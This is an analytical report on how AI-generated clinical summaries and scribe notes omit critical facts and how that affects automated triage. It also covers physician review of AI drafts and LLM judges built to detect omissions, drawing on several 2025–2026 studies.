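Invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose a hurried nurse reads 20 facts and stops. A 20-fact summary that includes the critical event 80% of the time will get the event to the nurse 80% of the time. A 60-fact summary that always includes the event, but at a random position, will do so only a third of the time. The longer summary has better event recall (100% against 80%) but is worse for this reader. Burying a fact is still different from omitting it, because moving the event to the top would fix the longer summary, while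 no reordering can help a summary that lacks the event.

The third objection is that most omissions are trivial. Most of the omissions Asgari and colleagues found in consultation notes were minor, and many missing facts matter less than a confusing sentence. According to TechTarget, Stanford researchers considered the high omission rate the biggest remaining hurdle, even though the physicians saw no potential for harm in most drafts. A hospital that tried to eliminate every omission would get longer summaries, in which important events would be easier to miss.

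Omissions are therefore not always worse than stylistic faults. When the reader acts on a summary without the source, omitting a critical event is more dangerous than a stylistic fault that still lets the reader find the event in time. Text so ambiguous, disordered or long that the reader misses the event should be classed with omissions, because it can have the same effect on treatment.

Applying the narrower claim requires deciding which events are critical, and models are not yet dependable at related judgements. In *CareTransition-Audit* (2026), six models and a clinician answered 46 questions about each of 50 discharge summaries. The best model agreed moderately with the clinician overall (kappa 0.496). On the "Important Alerts" questions, most models agreed with the clinician little more often than chance would predict.

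## Automated triage: what happens when the urgent fact does not reach the system

Unlike a nurse who doubts a summary, a triage program that receives only the summary cannot telephone the patient. The number of critical events it escalates therefore depends on how many the summary includes, as well as on how well the program identifies them.

### Which systems read the source

Remote monitoring, general practice, patient messaging and emergency intake can produce more information than staff have time to read. A language model can shorten it before a person or a program sets priorities. In general practice, for example, patients describe their problem in an online form, and the model can condense their answers for whoever sorts the queue. Facts can be lost when the patient decides what to mention and when the model shortens the text.

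Kim and colleagues at AnsibleHealth, a US company, built Sentinel, a home-monitoring agent that the company uses. Sentinel works directly from the raw reading and the patient's history, and it can also search the clinical notes, which it did for 62% of readings. It then chooses one of four levels, from an emergency that needs contact within an hour to no action.

Other systems work from the patient's own words. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of AMIE, a conversational system that took histories from 100 urgent-care patients before their appointments. ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, answers questions from the public and lets users connect their medical records, according to Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026).

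*Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) tests stroke care in a setup closer to triage from a summary. A model asks a patient up to 20 questions, writes up the answers as a medical record, and then uses that record to choose tests and actions. If the model leaves out a symptom that the patient reported, that symptom may have no effect on those choices.

Shukla and colleagues considered using their dementia summaries for automated triage and concluded that prompting alone cannot guarantee the completeness that triage requires. There seems to be no published trial of a triage program that read only such summaries, but a short calculation gives a rough idea of the likely loss.

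### The chance that an event gets through

A critical event can lead to escalation in two ways. The summary may report it and the triage program may recognise its urgency, or the summary may omit it and the program may escalate the patient for some other reason. Three quantities determine the total:

- r is the summary's event recall.
- s is the program's sensitivity when the summary states the event.
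- f is the chance of escalation when the summary does not state it.

Chance of escalation = r·s + (1 − r)·f

The best summaries in the dementia study included 45.7% of abnormal readings, so r = 0.457. The other two values are illustrative, with the program escalating 95% of included events (s = 0.95) and 5% of omitted ones (f = 0.05). Of 100 events, the summaries include about 46, and the program escalates 43 of those. It also escalates about 3 of the 54 omitted events, for a total of 46. It would escalate 95 if the summaries included every event.

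A better triage program would hardly help, because even with perfect sensitivity (s = 1) it would escalate only 48 of the 100 events. Raising event recall to 90% without changing the program would bring the total to 86.

A developer could also make the program more cautious. If f rose to 0.30, the total would be 60. But when a summary contains no hint of an event, the program cannot distinguish that day from an uneventful one, so it would also escalate about 30% of uneventful days. In practice, f can be higher than the false-alarm rate if the summary includes other worrying facts, or lower if it includes false reassurance.

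The figure of 46 only roughly indicates the danger to patients, because many of the abnormal readings behind the 45.7% would not need an urgent response. A summariser that reported the most serious events and omitted the mildest would do less harm than one with the same recall that omitted events regardless of severity.

### Adding an alarm that reads the raw data

A threshold alarm can run alongside the summary and check the readings directly. If E is the chance of escalation through the summary and a is the alarm's sensitivity, and the two fail independently, then:

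Chance of escalation by either route = 1 − (1 − E)·(1 − a)

Kim and colleagues tested such an alarm, a set of fixed limits, on 467 home readings for which at least two of three clinicians had agreed on a level. The alarm flagged 102 of the 104 readings that needed action within a day (98.1%). It also flagged 148 of the other 363 readings, while Sentinel flagged 52 of them.

The table applies these rates to an invented set of 1,000 readings, 100 of which are critical events. It assumes that triage from the summary escalates 5% of the uneventful readings.

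| Arrangement | Critical events escalated (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage from the summary | 46 | 45 | 51% |
| Threshold alarm | 98 | 367 | 21% |
| Summary and alarm in parallel | 99 | 394 | 20% |
| Sentinel, reading the source | 88 | 129 | 41% |

Adding the alarm to the summary catches 53 more events but produces 349 more false alarms, or between six and seven for each additional event. Almost all of the benefit comes from the alarm, which would catch 98 events without the summary. When a threshold can define an event, staff don't need a summary to raise an alert, though a summary may help them understand it.

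The extra false alarms can cancel the gain. If staff got used to them and acted on only half of all alerts, about 50 of the 100 events would get a response, barely more than the 46 without the alarm. Kim and colleagues cite studies in which staff overrode between 38% and 60% of alerts from monitoring and decision-support systems. Many of those overrides may have been justified, so the share of real events missed was probably smaller than these percentages. The researchers also attribute the failure of earlier heart-failure monitoring trials to large numbers of unfiltered alerts. A later trial, TIM-HF2, had doctors available day and night to respond and reduced deaths by 30%.

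The calculation also depends on the two routes failing independently. Suppose a weaker alarm catches 60 of the 100 events. If its failures are unrelated to the summary route's, the two routes together catch about 78. But if the 60 include all 46 that the summary route escalates, the alarm adds only 14, for a total of 60.

The two routes probably miss some of the same problems. Neither can report a high blood pressure on a day when the patient does not use the cuff, and both may miss a slow decline in which no single value looks wrong. The alarm's limits may also be too loose, as in the dementia project, where the alarm would have missed both of the high blood pressures that the summaries misreported. Kim and colleagues tested a second alarm that compared each reading with the patient's previous 30 days. It caught only 19 of the 104 readings that needed action because it treated persistently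 abnormal values as normal for that patient.

### Experiments that remove facts

The value of f in the calculation was a guess, but one experiment suggests what it might be. *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts* (Auger and Scott, 2026) simulated consultations with headache patients. Each case had 40 clinical features, and the simulated doctor asked about 100, 80, 60, 40 or 20% of them. Two models then read the transcripts and chose a follow-up. For life- or sight-threatening conditions, the researchers classed self-management and routine follow-up as unsafe.

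| Share of the history in the transcript | Unsafe triage, GPT-5.2 | Unsafe triage, GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.0% | 9.3% |
| 20% | 42.9% | 54.8% |

The percentages are consistent with about 43 emergencies at each level, so they are imprecise, but the increase is too large to be chance. The models also rarely reported that they lacked information. When asked whether to order a scan or a lumbar puncture (a test of the fluid around the spinal cord), GPT-5.2 could answer that it was inappropriate to decide, but did so only 5.2% of the time with full histories and 13.8% with the sparsest. In one group of patients with bleeding around the brain, both models advised against a lumbar puncture in every case where the transcript held 40% of the history or less, even when they had listed such a bleed as a possible diagnosis.

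Given only a fifth of the history, GPT-5.2 still sent 57% of the emergencies to urgent care. With f = 0.57, s = 0.93 and the same recall of 45.7%, the formula gives 73 escalations per 100 events instead of 46. That estimate is probably too optimistic for a summary that omits the one urgent fact, because Auger and Scott removed features without regard to urgency, and the remaining ones could still point to an emergency. A new headache also gives a triage system more reason for concern than a routine day of home monitoring does.

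Removing information can make a model more cautious. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) presented each case with and without objective data such as vital signs and laboratory results. For patients who could safely stay at home, ChatGPT Health recommended too much care in 34% of answers with the data and 95% without it. In the emergencies that it sometimes missed, under-triage was slightly less common without the data (47%) than with it (56%).

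The two results are compatible because the effect depends on what is missing. A model may be more cautious when normal test results are missing, because those results are reassuring. Without an alarming fact, such as a critical event, a sudden onset or a very low oxygen level, the patient looks less ill.

In a replication of *ChatGPT Health performance*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six newer models the same cases in the original format (*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*). For a 36-year-old with worsening asthma, all 12 answers recommended going to the emergency department when the case included measurements such as oxygen level, but only 4 of 12 did when it described symptoms alone.

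*Benchmarking Early Deterioration Prediction Across Hospital-Rich and MCI-Like Emergency Triage* (2026) removed vital signs from the data of 10,000 patients and found that prediction models depended most on breathing and oxygen measures. It retrained the models after each removal, so they could learn to work without the missing measurement, but a triage program that unexpectedly receives an incomplete summary cannot adapt in this way.

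### Facts that patients never pass on

A randomised study of 1,298 British adults shows that people who describe their own symptoms also omit facts. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave each participant a written medical scenario. Three groups could consult a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group could use any other source, such as an internet search. Participants then named possible conditions and chose a course of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

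When the models received the full scenario directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. In conversations with participants, they did so in only 66 to 73%. The participants' final answers included a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, which was worse than the control group. They chose the correct action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

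Only part of this loss came from missing input. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 the first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user added symptoms later. The further drop, from what the models said to what participants answered, happened after a relevant condition had already appeared on the screen.

A system that asks questions can recover some of the missing facts. In *ELICITED*, Zhu, Shi and Zhou (2026) had 11 models interview simulated emergency patients. After ten rounds of questions, the models had obtained 58 to 68% of the facts the patients could have given, and 43 to 57% of those about medical history and medicines. GPT-5.6 obtained 66% of all facts and Claude Fable 5 64%, so the strongest models had no clear advantage. Many of the remaining facts were probably irrelevant to urgency, since a triage interview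 is not meant to cover everything.

A record of the interview should distinguish "no" from "not asked". In *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (2026), clinicians who had interviewed a simulated patient marked 50% of the items on an assessment form as unclear or not addressed, while the language model marked 22% that way. Some of that gap may reflect better questioning by the model, but the researchers conclude that the model had a lower threshold for committing to an answer. If the form says that a patient has no suicidal thoughts when nobody asked, nothing on the form will prompt a triage program to check.

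The same problem affects programs that use structured data. *CRS-Triage* (2026), which proposes a triage method for incomplete evidence, warns that users may trust predictions from incomplete records as much as those from fuller ones. A developer could at least give the triage program a list of what the summary does not cover and have it send patients whose summaries have important gaps to a nurse.

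### Errors that a complete summary would not prevent

The best-known figure on AI triage mostly reflects a problem other than missing facts. Headlines reported that ChatGPT Health under-triaged more than half of emergencies. That figure, 51.6% (33 of 64 answers), comes from only two scenarios: the asthma attack and ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. The study also included four classic emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), and ChatGPT Health sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers about those. Across all six scenarios, it under-triaged in 17% of its answers.

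Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In 13 of them, ChatGPT Health had the measurements, including a low oxygen level and a raised carbon dioxide level that pointed to failing breathing. In several answers, it gave more weight to the patient still being able to speak in full sentences. These were errors of judgement, since the urgent facts were in the prompt. All five ketoacidosis errors also occurred with the laboratory results present.

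Some of the answers counted as under-triage may not have been errors. A doctor who reviewed cases for Fraile Navarro and colleagues disagreed that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department. The answer format also affected the results. On the same two scenarios, the six newer models under-triaged in 17% of answers in the original format. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words, the rate was 50% for free-text answers and 21% when the models had to reply with one letter. Every free-text answer counted as under-triage recommended same-day care, often with instructions to go to the emergency department if a home test was abnormal.

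Models can fail to use facts in their input. The clearest evidence is *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which gave six models successively longer parts of emergency conversations between nurses and patients. The priorities the models assigned were no more accurate with the full conversation than with the first four turns, which covered the patient's main complaint. When asked, the models could pick out warning signs from the later turns, but those signs did not make the priorities more accurate.

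Three emergency clinicians read 50 of the conversations and decided for themselves when they had enough information. Their agreement with the correct priority was between 0.89 and 0.94, on a scale where 1 is perfect and larger disagreements count more. The best model scored 0.30. The models scored 0.59 to 0.70 when they received cases as structured records instead of conversations. A list of events may therefore be more useful to a triage program than a narrative, even if both contain the same facts.

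Srirag and colleagues also found that deleting some of the later turns made almost no difference to the models' accuracy. The models were not using the deleted facts, so this result does not show that the facts were unimportant. To test the effect of an omission, researchers first need to show that the triage program responds to the fact when it is present.

A model's confidence does not identify errors of judgement either. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots were given every fact they needed but still under-triaged 23 emergencies. They reported high confidence each time, as they did for nearly all their answers.

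In the formula, these errors lower s, and omissions lower r. If s were 0.70 instead of 0.95, a program that received every event would escalate 70 of 100, and one that relied on the dementia summaries would escalate 35. Improving either the summaries or the triage would increase the number of events escalated, but neither improvement can replace the other.

### Why missed patients seldom appear in the results

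Missed events are harder to count than false alarms. When a program escalates a patient, a clinician checks the case and soon knows whether the alert was justified. If the program does not escalate the patient, often nobody checks. The patient may recover, go to another hospital or die at home, and the service may never connect the outcome with a summary from several days earlier.

This makes the measured sensitivity too high. If v is the share of missed events that eventually come to light, then:

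Apparent sensitivity = E ÷ (E + (1 − E)·v)

Suppose the true chance of escalation is 46%, as in the first calculation, and one in five missed events comes to light through a complaint or a hospital admission. For every 100 events, the service knows of the 46 it escalated and about 11 of the 54 it missed, so it calculates a sensitivity of 81%. If no missed events came to light, it would calculate 100%.

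Trials can similarly leave out relevant cases. Sivanathan and colleagues point out that clinic staff had already judged that the patients in the AMIE trial did not need emergency care, so the trial could not show whether the system would miss an emergency. They also discuss an autonomous telemedicine system whose leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of 1,094 consultations. That figure includes only cases in which the system was sufficiently confident; agreement was 87.0% in the excluded cases. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and several of their co-authors work for the company Atman Labs, but their criticism rests on the published designs of these trials.

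The evaluation of Sentinel included readings that the agent considered harmless, so it is more informative than a review of alerts alone. Kim and colleagues judged the agent against the majority vote of three clinicians because they considered it impracticable to trace what had happened to patients after single readings. All three clinicians agreed on only 43% of the readings. When the researchers compared each clinician with the other two, the clinicians identified 60% of emergencies on average and the agent 97.5%. The clinicians also had charts, notes and diagnoses, so this comparison does not show how much the agent gained from reading the source. If all the clinicians overlooked a deterioration, the researchers would have counted the agent's inaction as correct.

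In the follow-up review, two doctors re-graded 17 readings that the agent had rated at least two levels more urgent than the majority had. They could see the agent's reasoning, and they eventually rejected none of its escalations. The study's plan did not include the same review for the 38 readings that the agent had rated less urgent than the majority had, which is where a missed event would be.

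Under-triage is easier to measure in emergency departments than in home monitoring, because most emergency patients eventually see a clinician whatever their priority, while patients monitored at home get no such routine second assessment. Zhu and colleagues cite a study of more than five million emergency visits in which staff gave 32.2% of patients the wrong priority by the study's definition, but under-triaged only 3.3%.

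To measure its true sensitivity, a service has to review some of the patients it did not escalate. A random sample is the simplest method, but it needs to be large. If 10,000 days of monitoring contain 200 critical events and the program escalates 46% of them, it misses about 108, spread over some 9,400 days without an alert. A review of 300 of those days would find three or four of the missed events.

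A service can find more omissions by using software to compare the readings with the summaries, then reviewing the days when a summary leaves out an abnormal value. It would still need some random checks for events the software cannot recognise. In both cases, reviewers have to read the source, because they cannot detect an omitted event from the summary alone, any more than the triage program could.

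## AI scribe notes: whether reviewers and checking models notice what is missing

A reviewer who has the source can still overlook what a summary leaves out. The most detailed evidence comes from AI scribes, where the source is the consultation and the usual safeguard is a clinician reading and signing the note. In August 2026, Fox and colleagues published two linked papers on these notes. *One note in three* counts errors in notes from three commercial scribes, and the other tests whether language models can detect omissions in such notes.

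The lead author's email address is at Composo, where the researchers build commercial evaluation tools. The company has a commercial interest in finding that ordinary checks miss omissions and that a more elaborate check catches some of them. The researchers released their prompts, test notes and most of their results, so others can repeat the work, but they withheld the notes that the three products generated.

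### Counting errors in 565 notes

The researchers ran 142 consultations through the three products. Of these, 57 were recorded British consultations with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American ones, and the researchers wrote the other 40. One product wrote each note in two styles, which brought the total to 565 notes.

Claude Opus 5 searched every note 12 times. Eleven searches each looked for a particular type of error, and one looked for anything else. It proposed 13,678 possible errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to keep. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 then each compared these candidates with the note and the transcript. Both were told to reject a candidate if there was any defensible reason to do so, and a third model settled disagreements. After these checks, 618 candidates remained, and 177 notes (31.3%) contained at least one. Different searches often found the same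 error, so the researchers estimate that the 618 findings represent about 265 distinct errors.

Some of these errors might not occur in a clinic, because the products were tested without access to patient records. For example, when a recording did not include the patient's name, some notes contained an invented one. If invented identities and dates are not counted, the share of faulty notes falls to 24.8%.

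Omissions made up 143 of the 618 findings, or 23.1%. One note recorded a prescription but left out the patient's answer to a question about allergies. In another case, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note gave the resulting advice without the diagnosis.

Omissions made up a much larger share of the errors in earlier audits by human reviewers: 54% and 83% for two products in one study, and 76.3% and 86.3% in two others. Part of the difference comes from how the models reviewed candidate errors. They confirmed 24.6% of candidates from the search for invented content but only 6.1% from the search for omissions. A reviewer can often defend leaving a fact out, while a drug that nobody mentioned is plainly an error. If the models had confirmed candidates from both searches at the higher rate, the omission search would have produced about 315 findings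 instead of 78, and omissions would have been the largest class of error.

The share of errors that are omissions is also a poor guide to how much is missing. If a company removed every invented statement from its notes, omissions would make up a larger share of the remaining errors, although the notes would be no less complete. Counting the notes that have omissions avoids this problem. In *One note in three*, 15.4% of the notes had a confirmed omission, close to the 18% in the hospital pilot of 356 consultation notes.

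### Changing only the review instruction

The researchers then measured how much their strictness had affected the count. They had Claude Opus 5 review the 1,295 candidate errors from 115 of the notes again, this time under a lenient instruction. It had to keep a candidate if a reasonable reviewer would want the error corrected before the note entered the record, even if the error was minor or arguable. The model, evidence and settings stayed the same.

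| Instruction and reviewer | Candidates confirmed | Notes with a confirmed error | Omissions as a share of confirmed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, Claude Opus 5 | 121 (9.3%) | 27.8% | 22.3% |
| Strict, GPT-5.5 | 230 (17.8%) | 54.8% | 33.9% |
| Strict, both models and a tiebreak | 134 (10.3%) | 27.8% | 23.9% |
| Lenient, Claude Opus 5 | 1,023 (79.0%) | 96.5% | 28.2% |

With the lenient instruction, confirmed omissions rose from about 27 to about 288, or from 0.2 to 2.5 per note. Their share of all errors changed much less because other confirmed errors multiplied too. Replacing Claude Opus 5 with GPT-5.5 under the strict instruction changed the total less but still doubled the share of notes with an error.

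No answer key exists to show which standard is right. Two clinicians, one of them an author, reviewed 13 candidate errors that they did not know the strict review had rated important but rejected. They considered all 13 genuine errors, which suggests that the strict count is too low. But they also accepted 32 of the 33 confirmed errors they saw, so they may have tended to agree with whatever they were shown.

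A company could therefore report errors in 28% of its notes while a critic reported errors in 97% of the same notes, and both would be telling the truth. An omission rate, including the 47% from San Francisco and the 25% from Stanford, means little unless the reader knows what instructions the reviewers had, who or what they were, and whether the rate counts notes, sentences or errors.

Comparing products under a single standard is safer, but the result can still depend on which standard is used. Under the strict review, the share of candidates confirmed was about 4.5 times as high for one product as for another. Under the lenient review, the largest difference between products was 1.2-fold, and two products swapped ranks.

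### Building notes with a known omission

To test whether a checker can find omissions, researchers need notes in which they already know what is missing. Public collections of consultations include notes written by clinicians, which could in principle serve as the complete version. Fox and colleagues had models compare 98 of these notes with their transcripts, and every note had at least one material discrepancy, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other.

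They therefore built their own test notes from the transcripts:

1. A model listed the facts in a transcript without seeing any note, and three further model checks looked for mistakes in the list.
2. The researchers used the list to repair the existing note until it passed their checks. This became the clean note.
3. They made a flawed copy with a single error, either by removing one fact or by adding or altering something.
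4. Models from different developers checked that the error was really there and that the note still read naturally.

In a test on consultations that the researchers had written themselves, the first step recovered 646 of 650 known facts. Removing facts was harder than finding them, and the final check rejected 55 of 126 attempts to remove a fact completely, mostly because the fact still appeared somewhere or the text no longer read naturally. Nearly a third of the facts in the clean notes appeared in more than one place.

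The finished set has 500 pairs, each with a flawed note and a matching note without the error. The error is an omission in 298 pairs and a commission in 202. The main results use 495 of the pairs, including 293 with omissions.

### Comparing twins and judging a single note

The checkers in this study are LLM judges, language models that read the transcript and the note and give a verdict. The easier test compares a judge's verdicts on two twins. The judge earns a full point if it scores the flawed note lower and half a point if it scores both the same, so guessing gives an average of 0.5. One judge scored the incomplete note lower in 27% of the omission pairs and gave both notes the same score in 63%:

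Paired score = 0.27 + 0.63 ÷ 2 = 0.585

In most pairs, then, removing a fact made no difference to this judge's score.

In a clinic, the judge has no complete version of the note to compare with. It must decide whether to flag a note from that note alone, so the relevant figures are the share of incomplete notes it flags and its false-alarm rate on complete ones. This is harder than comparing two versions of the same note because a judge's scores also vary between notes for other reasons, and that variation can hide the small effect of one missing fact.

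Fox and colleagues tested eight judges, one for each combination of three choices. Each judge was told to check either only whether the transcript supported the note or also whether anything important was missing. It gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10. The researchers ran it either once or eight times, combining the eight answers.

| What the judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired score, commissions | Paired score, omissions | Omissions flagged | False alarms |
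|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support only | Yes/no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support only | Yes/no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support only | Score | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support only | Score | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
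| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

All eight judges were good at detecting errors of commission but poor at detecting omissions, even when they could compare the note with an error-free version. None was usable when given a single note without that comparison. The most sensitive judge flagged 42.3% of the incomplete notes, but also nearly a third of the complete ones.

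These judges all used one model from the GPT family. When the researchers gave two of the same prompts to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the gap between commissions and omissions remained, but one of its judges flagged 19.9% of incomplete notes with only 2.1% false alarms. How well a judge detects omissions therefore depends on the model, and newer models may do better.

### Why a missing fact is hard to find

Fox and colleagues' proposed explanation is that asking a model "is anything missing?" gives it nothing specific to check. A judge can check an invented allergy against the transcript, but an omitted allergy leaves no words in the note to check.

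Outside medicine, *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) used a very simple test to study the problem of noticing what is missing.

Fourteen language models received an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and had to list the missing lines. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and changes to computer code.

On poems, three of the models had F1 scores of nearly 99.5% when finding inserted lines, but between 30% and 74% when finding removed lines. F1 is high only when both precision and recall are high. Models also did worse when fewer lines were missing, which is discouraging for clinical notes, where a single missing fact may be the only error.

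Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause lies in attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs different positions in its input as it produces each word. The model can attend to the positions of an inserted line, but a deleted line leaves no positions in the edited copy. To test this, they marked each gap with the words "missing line". With these markers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 40.2% to 62.1%.

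This result fits the explanation but does not prove it, since a marker also shows where to look and would help a human reader too. The deleted line is still in the original text, so a model could in principle check the copy for each original line, as a simple program can. The models may therefore struggle partly because they don't do this search unless something prompts them to.

Every missing line counts in Fu and colleagues' test, but a judge checking a clinical note also has to decide whether the missing information matters. Developers also can't add markers to a clinical note to show where information is missing, because they would need to know where the omissions are.

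### Why rewording and voting did not help enough

Asking a judge to check completeness made it flag more notes, both complete and incomplete. Among the yes/no judges that answered once, the share of incomplete notes flagged rose from 9.6% to 40.3%, but false alarms also rose, from 8.9% to 31.8%, so the judges were not much better at telling the notes apart. Asking for a score reduced both rates.

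Voting can cancel random mistakes, but it does little if the judge misses the same fact each time. Asking the judge eight times instead of once raised the paired score for omissions by 0.036 on average.

One experiment tested changes to the prompt of a judge from the company's own product. The original prompt stated that omissions were not errors, and deleting that statement did not help. Adding an instruction to report clinically significant omissions raised the share of incomplete notes flagged from 13.1% to 25.6%, while false alarms stayed at 12.1%. The paired score was still only 0.556.

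Fox and colleagues also let a program rewrite the prompts, keeping versions that scored better on a small set of consultations. One new prompt gained 5.2 points on the consultations used to select it but scored 2.3 points lower than the original on other consultations. Without the second test, a developer would have adopted a prompt that was probably no better than the original.

Letting the judge models reason before they answered was more useful, and raised one judge's paired score from 0.570 to 0.670. More reasoning also improved the judges' detection of commissions, so the gap between omission and commission detection did not close.

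### Listing the facts and checking each one

The remedy that worked best replaces the open question with many specific ones. Fox and colleagues built it as a series of steps:

1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the clinically important facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. Another model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest by importance, which leaves about 38.
3. The judge decides whether each fact is fully present in the note, partly present or absent.
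4. A model takes a second look at the facts that seem to be absent.
5. The system flags the note if any fact graded critical is absent.

If the first step produced "the patient is allergic to clindamycin", the third step would check whether the note records that allergy. The judge then looks for a specific statement, and the clinician can see from the flag what is missing.

The last step matters because an average would hide the omission. One missing fact out of 38 lowers the share of facts present by only 2.6 percentage points, and that share varies by more than this among complete notes. On a smaller set of notes, flagging any missing critical fact detected 20.6% of omissions with a false-alarm rate of 2.1%. Averaging the same verdicts detected 7.6% at the same false-alarm rate.

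Asking specific questions improved the score more than supplying the list of facts did. Giving an ordinary judge the list but still asking for one overall score raised its paired score from 0.570 to 0.634. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact gave 0.786.

The second version does all of this in a single call to a model. Its prompt, written by the automatic rewriting program, also tells the model to list the facts first and then check them. The prompt did poorly in the original tests, where the judge had no room to reason, and became useful only when the researchers allowed it to. This version scores the note from 0 to 10, and any score below 10 counts as a flag.

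| | Separate steps | Single call |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions detected | 24.6% | 36.9% |
| Critical omissions detected | 39.7% | 58.9% |
| False alarms | 2.7% | 6.2% |
| Cost per note | $0.45 | $0.046 per call |
| Content of a flag | The missing fact and its importance | A score |

The rates for the single call come from a majority vote of three calls, so achieving them would cost about 14 cents per note.

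Both versions still miss most omissions. If 200 of 1,000 notes lacked an important fact, the version with separate steps would flag about 49 of them, along with about 22 of the 800 complete notes. Of the 929 unflagged notes, 151 (16%) would be incomplete, compared with 20% of all notes before the check. Flagged notes are therefore worth following up, but clinicians have little reason to trust a note just because it wasn't flagged.

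The researchers built both the test and the remedy by listing facts from transcripts, which could favour the remedy. They point out that another fact-listing method with entirely different prompts had a similar paired score. A physician who reviewed ten disagreements between the remedy and an ordinary judge also sided with the remedy in all ten, though this physician co-wrote the paper.

A stronger test used 261 notes from the three commercial products. The separate steps flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission, but also 22.4% of those in which the strict review had found no error. The single call flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of these false alarms may be real omissions, since the strict review rejected many candidates that a lenient one would have kept, so the measured false-alarm rate also depends on the review standard.

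The researchers then chose a new cut-off for the single call on the commercial notes, and it detected 32.2% with 5.2% false alarms. Each clinic would probably have to set its own cut-off this way. Detectors with statistical guarantees make that adjustment more formally.

Checking for listed facts in separate steps was worse at detecting commissions (invented statements) than every ordinary judge in the table, with a paired score of 0.661, because an invented statement does not remove any listed fact. A clinic that used the separate steps would need another checker for invented content. The single call did not have this weakness and scored 0.978.

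### Facts that survive in another part of the note

Both versions fail when a fact missing from one section of a note appears in another. Suppose a doctor finds signs of an inflamed gallbladder on examination. The examination section leaves out the finding, but the assessment mentions it as the reason for a scan. The judge checks only whether the note contains the finding, and the correct answer is yes, so the system does not flag the omission.

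The test set includes 57 omissions of this kind. The separate steps detected none, and the single call detected 4 (7%), which is about its false-alarm rate. In the full set, 55 of the 61 surviving mentions were under a different heading from where the fact had been.

It is debatable whether these 57 cases are omissions, because the note still includes the fact and a doctor who reads to the end will find it. Without them, the separate steps would have detected about 31% of omissions and the single call about 44%. But a doctor who reads only the examination section, or a program that takes only the allergy field, would still miss the fact. Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section separately but have not yet tested this.

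### What physicians catch when they review drafts

The main human comparison is a 2025 study by Joshua Biro and colleagues. In the study, 20 primary care physicians each reviewed 18 messages from fictitious patients and the AI-drafted replies, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Four of the drafts contained errors that the researchers had planted or selected for the test.

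Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four errors. One draft misspelled a drug name and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis.

According to epocrates, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with each error, so only 5 to 7 caught it. Only 5 caught the missing warning about ketoacidosis. Fox and colleagues note that the physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, unlike the LLM judges, which were much worse at catching omissions. However, the study had only four flawed drafts and 20 physicians, so it could have missed a moderate difference in how often physicians caught the two kinds of error.

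Some physicians edited a flawed draft without fixing its error. Between 7 and 9 physicians (35 to 45%) sent each flawed draft unchanged, but at least 13 missed each error, so at least 4 must have changed the text without fixing the problem. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in live pilots used few AI drafts and nearly always needed to edit those they used. Frequent editing shows that clinicians engage with the text, but they may be correcting its tone or length rather than errors.

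Medical Economics reports that 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound, which would be an example of the reliance bias described at the British regulator's workshop.

Surveys show that clinicians vary in how much they correct AI scribe notes. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British family doctors who used AI scribes, 44% reported finding errors in 10 to 30% of the documentation. While 41% corrected nearly all of their generated documentation, 16% corrected a tenth of it or less. These answers cover only the errors the doctors noticed.

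*One note in three* cites a company's study in which clinicians working without assistance found errors in 6.2% of AI notes, while an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The difference suggests how many errors might go unnoticed, though some of it may come from the automated reviewer being too strict.

### How much protection a signature provides

Unlike the physicians in Biro's experiment, a clinician signing a scribe's note took part in the consultation and may remember what the patient said. This advantage probably fades if they sign at the end of a long day. Fox and colleagues did not measure how many errors clinicians catch at sign-off, so the figure of a quarter to a third is only a rough guide.

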